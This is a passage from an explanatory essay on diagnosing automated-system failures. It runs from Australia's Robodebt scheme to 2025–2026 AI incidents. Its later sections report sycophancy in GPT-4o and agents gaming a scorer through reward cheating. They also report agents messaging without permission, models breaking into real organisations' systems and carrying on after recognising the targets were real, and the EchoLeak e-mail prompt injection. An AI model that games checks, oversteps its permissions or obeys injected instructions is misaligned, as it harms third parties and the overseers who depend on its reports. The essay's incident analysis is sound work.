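*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), a study of how people challenge automated decisions, calls this reversal of the burden of proof the key legal problem with the scheme. The reversal is closely connected to the averaging, because an average is not evidence of what someone earned in a given fortnight, even if the recipient does not respond. The Federal Court accepted this in late 2019, when it declared that averaged income could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed.

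### The warnings

Government lawyers raised the problem before the scheme began. The table shows the main warnings and what officials did about them, according to the Royal Commission.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' own lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | Social Services told Human Services that the law would have to change |
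| February 2015 | A brief told the two ministers the same | Scott Morrison, the Minister for Social Services, agreed that the departments should work on the necessary changes, but the scheme went ahead without them |
| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked whether averaging was lawful | Social Services obtained new in-house advice that supported averaging "as a last resort" |
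| By mid-2018 | Members of a review tribunal had cancelled debts because averaging alone proved nothing | Human Services corrected those cases, did not appeal, and carried on averaging |
| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible | Nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it |
| March 2019 | The government's solicitors found no legal basis for a debt that a woman was challenging in court | Human Services recalculated her debt as nil, hoping to end the case, and sought the Solicitor-General's opinion |
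| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaging could not support a debt without further evidence of steady income | The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November |

The most revealing change came between February and March 2015. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March did not mention averaging, and it stated that the scheme needed no new legislation and would not change how the government assessed income. Yet Human Services planned the same 866,857 reviews, with expected savings of $1.1 billion instead of $1.2 billion. The Royal Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved could have believed the plan had fundamentally changed. Making it lawful would have meant retrospectively changing the terms on which people had received benefits years before, and the commission was certain that Parliament and the public would have resisted.

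The evidence about who saw the first legal opinion is incomplete. According to Law Society Journal's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*, Social Services received the advice in November 2014, and the commission found no evidence that it passed the advice to Human Services at the time. But Social Services did tell Human Services throughout January and February 2015 that the law would have to change. An official at Human Services could therefore have known the advice's conclusion without reading its reasons.

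In 2017, Social Services first gave the Ombudsman only its new, favourable advice. When he pressed for any earlier advice, senior officials handed over the 2014 advice and said that Human Services had since changed the process to let recipients correct the tax data. This was untrue, because the original plan already let them do so. The Ombudsman reported in April that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information. Ministers and officials then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

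### An omission or a choice?

If Robodebt was a specification failure, officials set out to recover overpayments cheaply but left out the constraint that benefits depend on actual fortnightly income. The scheme's hurried start gives this reading some support. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) says that Tenille Collins, an assistant director at Human Services, was uneasy in 2014 that nobody had tested the proposal with policy staff, lawyers or outside groups. A director, Jason Ryman, shared her reservations but felt rushed. Kylie Kilgour, who later led an anti-corruption investigation into the scheme, lists ignorance of the law and rushed timelines among four factors that contributed to the misconduct she found, according to The Westminster Tradition's *Kylie Kilgour, Deputy Commissioner at the NACC*. The other two are pressure from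 senior people and a failure to work with lawyers.

Social Services raised the constraint before Cabinet considered the proposal, and the proposal went forward without it, which makes it hard to call this an omission. Either the people responsible did not insist on the constraint, or someone made sure they did not hear about it.

It may be both a specification failure and misuse, because different officials ordered different things. Cabinet's committee approved a proposal that kept the existing method of assessing income, so the scheme was not what ministers had ordered. It did largely follow the department's rules for running it, but it never met the standard Parliament had set in the Social Security Act. An investigator who reports that the system "did what officials ordered" therefore needs to say which officials and which document.

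Misuse depends on knowledge, so the investigator has to start with what people knew when they designed the rule. Someone who has never heard that averaging conflicts with the Act may write it into a scheme in good faith, but the claim to good faith is much weaker if they have read a brief explaining that the law must change first. Morrison's defence was that averaging was already an established practice. Human Services had averaged incomes before 2015, but in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement that the figure was right. An official who knew of the old practice might have thought the new one was the same, at least until a lawyer explained the difference.

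What officials knew can't be the only test, because that would reward organisations for not finding out. If officials leave unwelcome advice in draft, as they did in 2018, they can later say that they never received a final opinion. Officials may also be honestly ignorant because they relied on reassuring documents. A manager who joined in the summer of 2017 and read only the Ombudsman's report could reasonably have believed that averaging was lawful. How officials respond to warnings is better evidence of intent, because they have reason to check a warning if they made a mistake and to bury it if they acted deliberately. Human Services repeatedly settled individual complaints but kept the rule.

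The investigator also has to ask who could have changed the rule. A programmer who wrote the code that divided a year's income, or an officer who answered calls from distressed recipients, may have fully understood the problem, but blaming either would repeat the error of blaming front-line operators for a system's faults. Ministers and department heads could have suspended averaging at any time.

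These tests can lead to different diagnoses for two schemes that run the same code. Suppose Human Services had introduced averaging without anyone raising legal concerns, and had suspended it within weeks of the first tribunal decision against it. The letters and calculations would have been identical, but specification failure would be the better diagnosis.

The diagnosis can change within a single scheme for the same reason. Robodebt may have begun as a specification failure in 2014, when officials sketched a way to save money without working through the law. By March 2015, somebody had removed a known problem from the description that Cabinet received. According to the Royal Commission, the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality became apparent at the beginning of 2017. Newspapers had published dozens of accounts of wrong debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service had written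 to the minister explaining how averaging produced them. From then on, misuse better describes what the two departments did, although many of their staff had no part in it.

### Who answered for it

Misuse by an organisation does not prove that any particular person was corrupt. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first decided to take no action. An official inspector then found that the anti-corruption commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six, and an outside reviewer recommended an investigation. The anti-corruption commission published the resulting report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), in March.

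It found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officers at Social Services in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Neither case went to prosecutors, because there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, and what people had admitted during the investigation could not be used in a criminal trial.

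The investigation cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services. The Royal Commission had found that Morrison understood the proposal relied on averaging, and that his evidence about being told of an established practice was untrue. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, says the new findings clear him of misleading Cabinet and show that his evidence about the longstanding practice was not untrue.

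The finding against Withnell also complicates the Royal Commission's view that nobody closely involved could have thought the plan had changed. If he misled the officers at Social Services, some of them may have thought it had. One author can intend a line in a Cabinet proposal to deceive while another believes it is true, so a post-mortem should record what each person knew rather than attribute a single state of mind to "the department".

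The number of people affected depends on who is counted. Jones's *Fearful and forceless* reports that 433,000 people had unlawful debts totalling $1.73 billion. The Royal Commission found that about 381,000 people were due refunds worth $746 million, while the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. The Royal Commission also linked the scheme to at least three suicides.

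The original proposal had promised savings, but the scheme led to a class action, which the government settled in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to begin. The settlement included $112 million in compensation, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*. After the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, the claimants returned to court and the government agreed to pay another $475 million. A court approved this in June 2026, which brought the total cost to more than $2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

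In the autumn of 2026, the company that financed the robodebt class action was appealing over its share, according to Caulfield (2026) in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*. The government was also preparing a law to exempt compensation for about 125,000 people from tax and income tests, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

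### Why "the algorithm failed" leads to the wrong repair

The robodebt computer divided correctly, but officials drew the wrong conclusion from the result. TRT World attributes the false debts to a "faulty automated algorithm", which many readers would take to mean that the computer miscalculated. Paul Henman, a professor who made a submission to the Royal Commission, objects to such explanations in an article subtitled "Why robodebt was not a techno-failure", which is listed in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025).

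The wording matters because Human Services treated the problem as technical in 2017. After the public outcry, it paused the online system to improve recipients' experience and hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers to help with its clumsier parts. But the department kept averaging, and the scheme continued for more than two years after the pause. The Ombudsman's report also criticised technical problems while accepting the debts as accurate. A clearer website might have helped more people find the right form, but the woman in the example would still have had to disprove a debt that the department had no evidence for.

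If ignorance of the law had been the only cause, the right fix would have been a better review of requirements, with lawyers checking the proposed rule against the Act and testers trying it on someone who worked for half a year. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended similar measures, including that the government consult front-line staff and welfare organisations about new programmes and document the assumptions behind expected savings.

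But Social Services had carried out a legal review in 2014 and it had found the fault. Another review would have helped only if its findings reached people who were willing to act on them. Several recommendations therefore concern what happens to advice after someone has given it:

- Every new policy proposal should state whether it needs a change in the law, and any legal advice on that question should go to Cabinet with it.
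- Departments should finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they have not.
- Public servants should have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman with investigations.
- The tribunal's successor should publish important first-level decisions on social security.
- The public service commissioner should be able to investigate former heads of departments.

Attaching the 2014 advice to the Cabinet proposal would have had the best chance of preventing the harm. Ministers might still have gone ahead, but they would have done so knowingly, and an investigator could have assigned responsibility without reconstructing what each of them had understood. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported that the government had since implemented the recommendations on the budget process and the Ombudsman, and the Commission made no recommendations of its own.

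*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes an argument by Kereopa-Yorke and others, who attribute the failure instead to the lack of an auditable layer between the policy and its operation. Such a layer would include published criteria for testing decisions and a channel for escalating problems. This would have helped recipients, whose debt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the sum. It would probably have done less to change the minds of senior officials, who already knew how the rule worked and had received advice against it.

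The Royal Commission also recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. Public consultation ended in January 2025, but by November 2026 the Attorney-General's Department had not announced when it would publish a draft framework, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026). Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, had introduced a bill that would require agencies to tell people about automated decisions, explain those decisions and allow a review.

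The Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research organisation, warned that month that the government could repeat Robodebt. One of its examples is a tool that decides how much home care older people receive. The tool regularly underestimates their needs, and assessors are not allowed to correct its results. That may have begun as an honest mistake in the specification, but the officials responsible for the tool have now had a public warning.

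## Do the distinctions still work when behaviour is learned rather than written?

An investigator looking into Robodebt could point to the rule that spread a year's income over 26 fortnights and compare it with the Social Security Act. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has no such rule for its conduct. It calculates a probability for each word that could come next, picks one, and repeats. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers that the developer's computers adjusted during training, and nobody can look up a policy on flattery or medical advice among them.

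Developers shape the behaviour indirectly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual steps. The company takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it on examples of ideal answers. The model then writes answers, and the company rates them with *reward signals*, which score whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, liked by users and so on. *Reinforcement learning* uses these scores to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Once the model is in use, the developer puts written instructions, the *system prompt*, before each conversation, and serving software runs the model on many computers.

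Suppose the hospital group's patient chatbot tells a man with chest pain to rest and see how he feels tomorrow. Training may have rewarded soothing answers because users liked them. Or the rewards may have been right, but nearly all the training conversations about pain concerned minor complaints, so the model learned to reassure everyone. An administrator may have added "do not alarm patients" to the system prompt. The serving software may have dropped the sentence in which the man mentioned his left arm. Or the model may be unable to tell a heart attack from indigestion.

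| Possible source of the bad answer | How to test it alone | Closest of the four causes |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Retrain without the suspect reward signal | Misstated objective |
| The way training generalised | Retrain with the missing kind of conversation added | None fits well |
| Instructions at run time | Delete the administrator's line and rerun | Operators' choices, or a misstated objective |
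| Serving software | Run the same conversation on a server known to work | Software bug |
| Lack of ability | Ask directly, in several ways, what the symptoms suggest | None, unless the training data lacked such cases |

A test that requires deleting a line of code takes a minute, but one that requires retraining a large model is slow and expensive, and the new model may differ from the old one in ways nobody intended.

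Chance complicates all these tests. The hospital's scoring program gave the same score each time, but a chatbot picks its words partly at random, so the investigator has to compare rates. Suppose she runs the man's conversation 100 times with the administrator's line and gets the dangerous answer 30 times, then runs it 100 times without the line and gets that answer twice. About 28 of every 30 dangerous answers depended on the line, so it very probably caused this one. If the number had fallen only to 20, the line would account for about a third of the dangerous answers, and a court that required a cause to be more likely than not would probably be unconvinced.

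### The right reward and the wrong goal

*Goal misgeneralisation* happens when developers reward the right thing but the system learns to pursue something else that earned the same reward in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the standard example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a program to run past obstacles in a video game to reach a coin, and rewarded it only for getting the coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program tended to ignore it and run to the far right, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully.

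None of the four causes describes this well. The researchers wanted the program to get the coin and rewarded exactly that, so the objective was right. The code worked and no operator interfered. Unrepresentative data comes closest, because the training levels never showed a coin anywhere else, and adding such levels helps. But the gap in the data explains only why training could not separate two goals, not why the program learned one rather than the other. The outcome also differs from that of the face-analysis services, which became unreliable on faces they had rarely seen, because the game program remained competent but pursued the wrong goal.

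A learned system's revealed behaviour can differ from its design even when no line of code is faulty, although an investigator would expect a bug. A manager who blames the objective instead may rewrite a reward that was correct.

Training a language model on one task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure, and the model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code. They repeated the training but changed only the user's request, which now gave a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as a computer security class. The malicious answers largely disappeared. This but-for test on the training showed that the insecure code alone was not enough to produce the effect.

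### Google DeepMind's division of the risks

Some AI developers sort failures by intent and knowledge instead of by where the fault lies. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out the version that Google DeepMind uses. They are mainly concerned with harms severe enough to affect humanity as a whole, but they define four areas that apply to AI in general:

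- **Misuse:** a user deliberately instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without knowing that it will. An agent running a power grid might overload a line because it was unaware that the line needed maintenance.
- **Structural risks:** harm arises from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented it.

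Shah and colleagues divide the areas by which actor, if any, has bad intent. They class a harm as misalignment rather than a mistake if the system knew that its developer would not want it. They use "know" very broadly, to include a learned "instinctive" bias and a model that has learned in training to regard a harmful action as good. They also say that the areas overlap and do not cover everything.

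Their purpose is to group harms that need similar safeguards. Monitoring and restricted access help guard against an adversary, human or artificial, while ordinary testing can prevent many mistakes. A post-mortem needs finer distinctions, because the hospital software that ranked patients by cost, the face-analysis services and Knight's router would presumably all count as mistakes, though each needed a different repair. Robodebt doesn't fit their definition of misuse, because the officials who ordered the averaging were not users defying a developer.

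Goal misgeneralisation can be either a mistake or misalignment. The game program had no information about what the researchers wanted, so its failure looks like a mistake. A language model that can recite its developer's rules and still pursues a forbidden goal would be misaligned. To tell the two apart, an investigator has to establish what information the model had about its developer's intentions. The main evidence is often the reasoning the model writes out before it acts, which may be incomplete or misleading.

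### Three chatbot failures in 2025

In three well-known failures of 2025, a chatbot that had worked acceptably began to give bad answers. The failures looked much the same to users, but the companies attributed one to a faulty combination of rewards, one to an unauthorised instruction and one to a set of software bugs.

OpenAI finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the system prompt that Sunday night to limit the damage, then spent about a day restoring the previous version.

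OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the chatbot's flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its fuller account of 2 May described an update that combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It also suspected that the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the problem worse.

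If that is right, this was a specification failure. The training rewards departed from the company's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The investigators therefore did not have to reconstruct the ideal specification.

Restoring the old version showed that the update had caused the flattery, but not which part of the update. OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial on its own and "may have played a part" in combination. In the invented care programme, two faults masked each other because either was enough to do the harm. The changes in OpenAI's update may have been harmful only in combination, which testing them one at a time would also miss. To find out which changes mattered, the company would have had to train versions that each left out one change. OpenAI described no such experiment in its account and called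 the diagnosis an "early assessment".

In a trial before the release, a small number of users seemed to like the new model. But the new reward signal also measured what users liked, so the trial had the same weakness as testing the hospital software against cost. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway and later called that decision wrong, so a choice by its staff also contributed.

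Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, failed more abruptly. On 14 May it began to raise claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. When a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok supplied them and then went on about white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change to the system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said it had reversed the change, which had bypassed its review process (statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*, 2025).

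The pattern supports xAI's account. The behaviour started suddenly, concerned a single topic whatever the question, and lasted a few hours, as it would if someone had added an instruction. According to Space Daily, one of Grok's replies also included the claim that its creators had instructed it to address the topic. A chatbot's account of itself is usually weak evidence, but a model processes the system prompt as part of its text, so it can repeat an instruction from there. It could not reliably determine who wrote the instruction or whether they had permission.

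This was misuse by an insider if an employee acted against company policy, but a bad choice of objective by the company if someone with authority had approved the instruction. xAI stated without qualification that the change was unauthorised, but did not say what had happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). A second unauthorised change in three months suggests that the lack of controls mattered as much as the person responsible. xAI's remedies fit that reading. IT-Online reported that the company promised extra checks on prompt changes and a round-the-clock monitoring team, and began publishing Grok's system prompts so that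 outsiders could review them.

Anthropic's failure was harder to see. In August, users complained that its Claude models were giving worse answers, and the first complaints were hard to tell from the usual grumbling. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published in September, denied that the company ever lowers quality to cope with demand and traced the problem to three bugs in the software and servers that run the models:

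- **Misrouted requests:** some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of them at first. A routine change to the distribution of traffic on 29 August made it worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour.
- **Corrupted output:** a wrong setting occasionally made very unlikely words probable, so that an answer in English might contain Thai or Chinese characters.
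- **A compiler bug:** a fault in the program that translates code for Anthropic's specialised chips sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration.

A workaround that engineers added in December 2024 for a related fault had hidden the compiler bug. The following August, they fixed what they thought was the root cause and removed the workaround, which exposed the bug. They isolated it with a short piece of code that gave wrong results on the specialised chips and correct ones on ordinary processors. Claude also runs on other companies' cloud platforms, which neither the corrupted output nor the compiler bug affected. This comparison is rather like the one between Knight's servers.

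Anthropic confirmed that the compiler bug had affected Haiku 3.5 and found complaints about Opus 3 that were consistent with it. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but undid the change there too as a precaution. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's usual tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and the company's privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

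All three companies found the cause by undoing a recent change. This method locates the cause more precisely when the change is small. It could isolate an instruction in Grok's prompt or a setting on Anthropic's servers, but in GPT-4o it could only narrow the cause to a bundle of training changes.

### When AI agents broke into real systems

The cases of 2026 concern AI *agents*, language models that can run programs and carry out long series of actions. Developers test how well agents can hack by having them break into practice computers and find a hidden piece of text. They usually switch off some safeguards to measure everything the model can do. In several such tests, agents got into the systems of real organisations.

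In the largest case, in July, agents at OpenAI got round the controls meant to keep them offline and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the intrusion to four patterns of misaligned behaviour, as well as missing safeguards and a slow response to warnings. The agents cheated to get rewards, kept going on tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted goals from one another.

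The evidence for persistence is fairly strong. None of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the unauthorised message board they had created. The evidence about training is more tentative. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model involved and found that elaborate cheating had become more common and that the training had then rewarded it, which "may have contributed" to what happened in July. To that extent the reward was faulty, which is a specification failure.

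Unauthorised communication looks more like misgeneralisation, because nobody had stated a wrong objective. OpenAI rewards some agents for working together on a shared task, and it believes other agents extended this habit to settings where they had different tasks and no permission to communicate.

OpenAI also ran a version of the but-for test. It built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during the same kind of task, then added the system prompt and surrounding software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. The tendency could fall by a factor of more than 100. The missing safeguards were therefore probably a cause of most of the harm, but the test changed the prompt and the software together, so it can't separate their effects.

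OpenAI gave limited access to three outside researchers, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at the company, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In it, Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, reports that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every task, and that they then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* explains that the motive METR reconstructed was to understand how the scorer worked.

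OpenAI calls the search for solutions online a primary driver, so the two accounts differ in emphasis but are compatible. OpenAI also found that many agents already had the right answer and carried on because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the extra effort could not have raised their scores. The difference in emphasis affects the choice of fix, because hiding the answers better would not stop agents that already had them and were trying to satisfy a scorer.

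OpenAI asked the outside researchers to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out the training and the first warnings. An internal team had noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in May. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and that OpenAI let the run continue. Investigators who can examine only the week of the harm can describe what agents did but will have trouble testing where the behaviour came from.

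Anthropic first gave a very different explanation for its own incidents. After OpenAI's disclosure, it searched about 141,000 test runs and found that three Claude models had gained access to three real organisations. The instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the tests, the connection was open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, judged the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that surrounds a model and carries out its actions.)

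Meta gave a similar explanation. According to Tech Trenches' *How Four AI Labs Breached Nine Real Companies*, a spokesman told Reuters in August that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access during a test. This explains the access but not what the model did with it.

Anthropic revised its account on 9 September. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which the company's first search had missed. Anthropic had since widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. According to Xakep's *Anthropic* (2026), a Russian news report, the misconfiguration was still part of the explanation, but Anthropic now also identified two faults in the models' behaviour. The models relied too heavily on what they had been told about the setting, and they might continue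 with a task even when it could harm real people.

### Is "a misconfigured test" a full diagnosis?

There is a good case for the operational explanation. If the connection had been closed, the models could not have reached any real organisation. They were told to attack, and their instructions falsely said that everything around them was part of the exercise. Tech Trenches adds that a sentence in a prompt cannot block an action. Its author had given a coding agent permission to publish code, along with a written rule not to publish unless asked, and the agent published anyway. He blamed himself, because only the permission had any technical force.

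The but-for test nevertheless finds several causes. The table applies it to Anthropic's four incidents.

| Factor corrected, with nothing else changed | Probable result |
|---|---|
| Close the internet connection | No intrusion |
| State which systems the models may attack | Probably no intrusion, in Anthropic's view |
| Switch on the safeguards of the public models | Intrusion blocked, in Anthropic's view |
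| Make the command for ending the test work | Probably no intrusion in January; no change in the other three |
| Use a model that stops when the target appears real | A shorter intrusion, or none |

The fourth row refers to the January incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own task impossible and tried eight times to end the session. A fault in the test software blocked the command, and the model then went on looking for a target, found another organisation's machine and treated it as part of the exercise. Anthropic considers this incident less serious because the model tried to stop. In this run, at least, a software bug was a cause in the ordinary sense.

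The last row concerns the models themselves. In the July report, Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 wrote that its action would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, but only after breaking in. All three models had been given the same false statement and the same open connection, so these can't explain why the models behaved differently.

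Anthropic warned that these were separate incidents with different tasks, not a controlled comparison. Its later simulations come closer to one. Mythos 5 took at least one seriously harmful action in 82% of test runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%, Xakep reports. These results show that the failure rate depends heavily on the model, and that even the newer models often fail. The company designed the tests to provoke bad behaviour, so the figures don't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use.

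This resembles the substitution test for human operators. Blaming a model achieves little, but the comparison shows whether retraining or replacing it would help. It also suggests where else the same problem could occur, since a developer may use the model in many places.

Another incident makes it harder to accept the misconfiguration as a complete explanation. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, so an accidental connection cannot have been the cause.

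The companies' own arguments also depend on the models' choices. According to Tech Trenches, Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had reached three companies in May, and said it had not published the incidents partly because the model stopped each time. Anthropic likewise treated its newest model's decision to stop as grounds for cautious optimism. If a model's decision to stop counts in its favour, then its decision to continue must be part of the explanation when it does not stop.

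Under Shah and colleagues' definitions, one faulty test setting could therefore lead to different diagnoses. Mythos 5 acted on a false belief, which looks like a mistake, unless its earlier doubts count as knowledge. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real system, which is closer to misalignment, although in two runs it had found a reason to think the attack was allowed. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote that their actions were probably unauthorised and went ahead, while others that found the same message board refused to take part. The agents' coordination might suggest a structural risk, but the intrusion doesn't meet that definition because proper isolation by one company would have prevented it.

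Diagnosing only one of the two causes is risky because the developer will then fix only that one. If the developer just closes the connection, the model may do the same thing wherever someone gives it access, while retraining alone leaves the developer relying on the model's good behaviour whenever a test leaks. The post-mortem should list the open connection and the model's conduct as separate causes, each with its own repair.

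It is still unclear why the models behaved as they did. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to ask whether a developer can trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the planned remedies would address its root causes. METR acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. Anthropic reports that METR has signed an agreement with it to investigate the four Claude incidents, with access to records from outside the periods in which they occurred. OpenAI's evidence that cheating rose during one training run is a useful lead, but it does not prove that the run caused the intrusion. A stronger test would be to repeat the training without rewarding the cheating, then put the new model through the same evaluation.

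## What records does a diagnosis need, and how reliable are the diagnoses made today?

The outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face intrusion saw too short a period to trace the agents' behaviour back to their training. Investigators of older systems depended just as heavily on the records people had kept.

| Suspected cause | Records that test it | A case where they mattered |
|---|---|---|
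| Misstated objective | Dated statements of purpose, such as board papers, tenders and legal advice, and the specification itself | Legal advice from 2014 showed that officials had heard of Robodebt's flaw before the scheme began |
| Software bug | Version histories, deployment logs, configuration files and test results | The SEC could establish that one of Knight Capital's eight servers lacked the new code |
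| Unrepresentative data | Notes on where the data came from, whom they cover and what the label measures | The face-analysis companies did not disclose their training data, so the auditors could only infer the cause |
| Operators' choices | The instructions in force, the screen as staff saw it, overrides and calls for help | Lee Castleton's 91 calls showed that he had reported his shortfalls |

Each record needs a date and an author. If a specification is undated, someone may have rewritten it after the harm came to light. Authorship mattered in the Horizon case because Fujitsu's staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts, so an entry did not prove that the sub-postmaster had made it.

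Complaints are worth keeping too. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites research on cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A hospital that deletes complaints after answering them may lose the only sign that its software treats one group of patients badly.

### Records from AI agents

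An AI agent's behaviour depends on the web pages it reads, the programs it can run and the replies it gets from them, as well as on its training. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the possible causes of an incident into system factors (how developers trained and built the agent), contextual factors (the task, tools and information it had) and cognitive errors (failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly). "Cognitive error" here means a visible mistake and does not assume a human-like mind. An investigator needs three kinds of record to tell these causes apart:

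- **Activity logs** contain every instruction, web page and tool reply that reached the model, the reasoning it wrote out, and what it did. They also cover the software around the model, such as the filters that check its answers.
- **System documentation and access** include the exact model version, the training methods, a log of recent changes, and settings such as the random seed. For a serious incident, investigators may need to run the same model themselves.
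- **Tool records** show which tools the agent had, what permissions came with them, what errors occurred, and what state each tool was in before and after the agent used it.

EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how hard it is for outsiders to diagnose a failure without these records. An attacker could send an e-mail with hidden instructions that led the assistant to reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it, and public advisories describe the attack. But as Ezell and colleagues point out, outsiders can't tell whether Copilot mistook the hidden instructions for genuine requests or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Better separation of e-mail text from users' instructions might solve the first problem but not the second.

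A diagnosis also needs more than a transcript of what the agent wrote. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes an agent that asks another service to create a support ticket. The service creates it, but the agent's program crashes before saving the reply. After a restart, the transcript may show only an unanswered request, so a retry could create a second ticket. Someone reading the transcript later could not tell whether the agent had asked twice or the software had repeated one request. Separate entries for sending the request, creating the ticket and saving the reply would show where the process stopped. At Dalmellington, similar records made it possible to tell a software error from theft. Jarmak acknowledges that no controlled study has compared such detailed event records with plain transcripts.

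Developers often don't keep records for long. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. If a hospital discovered in June that its chatbot had given dangerous advice in February, a log kept for 30 days would already have been deleted.

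Keeping every log would risk exposing the private conversations they contain. Sidhu and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes recover personal details even after a company has disguised or aggregated them. As a compromise, Ezell and colleagues propose that developers keep logs longer when an agent does riskier work, such as helping people make financial decisions.

### Diagnosing from public reports

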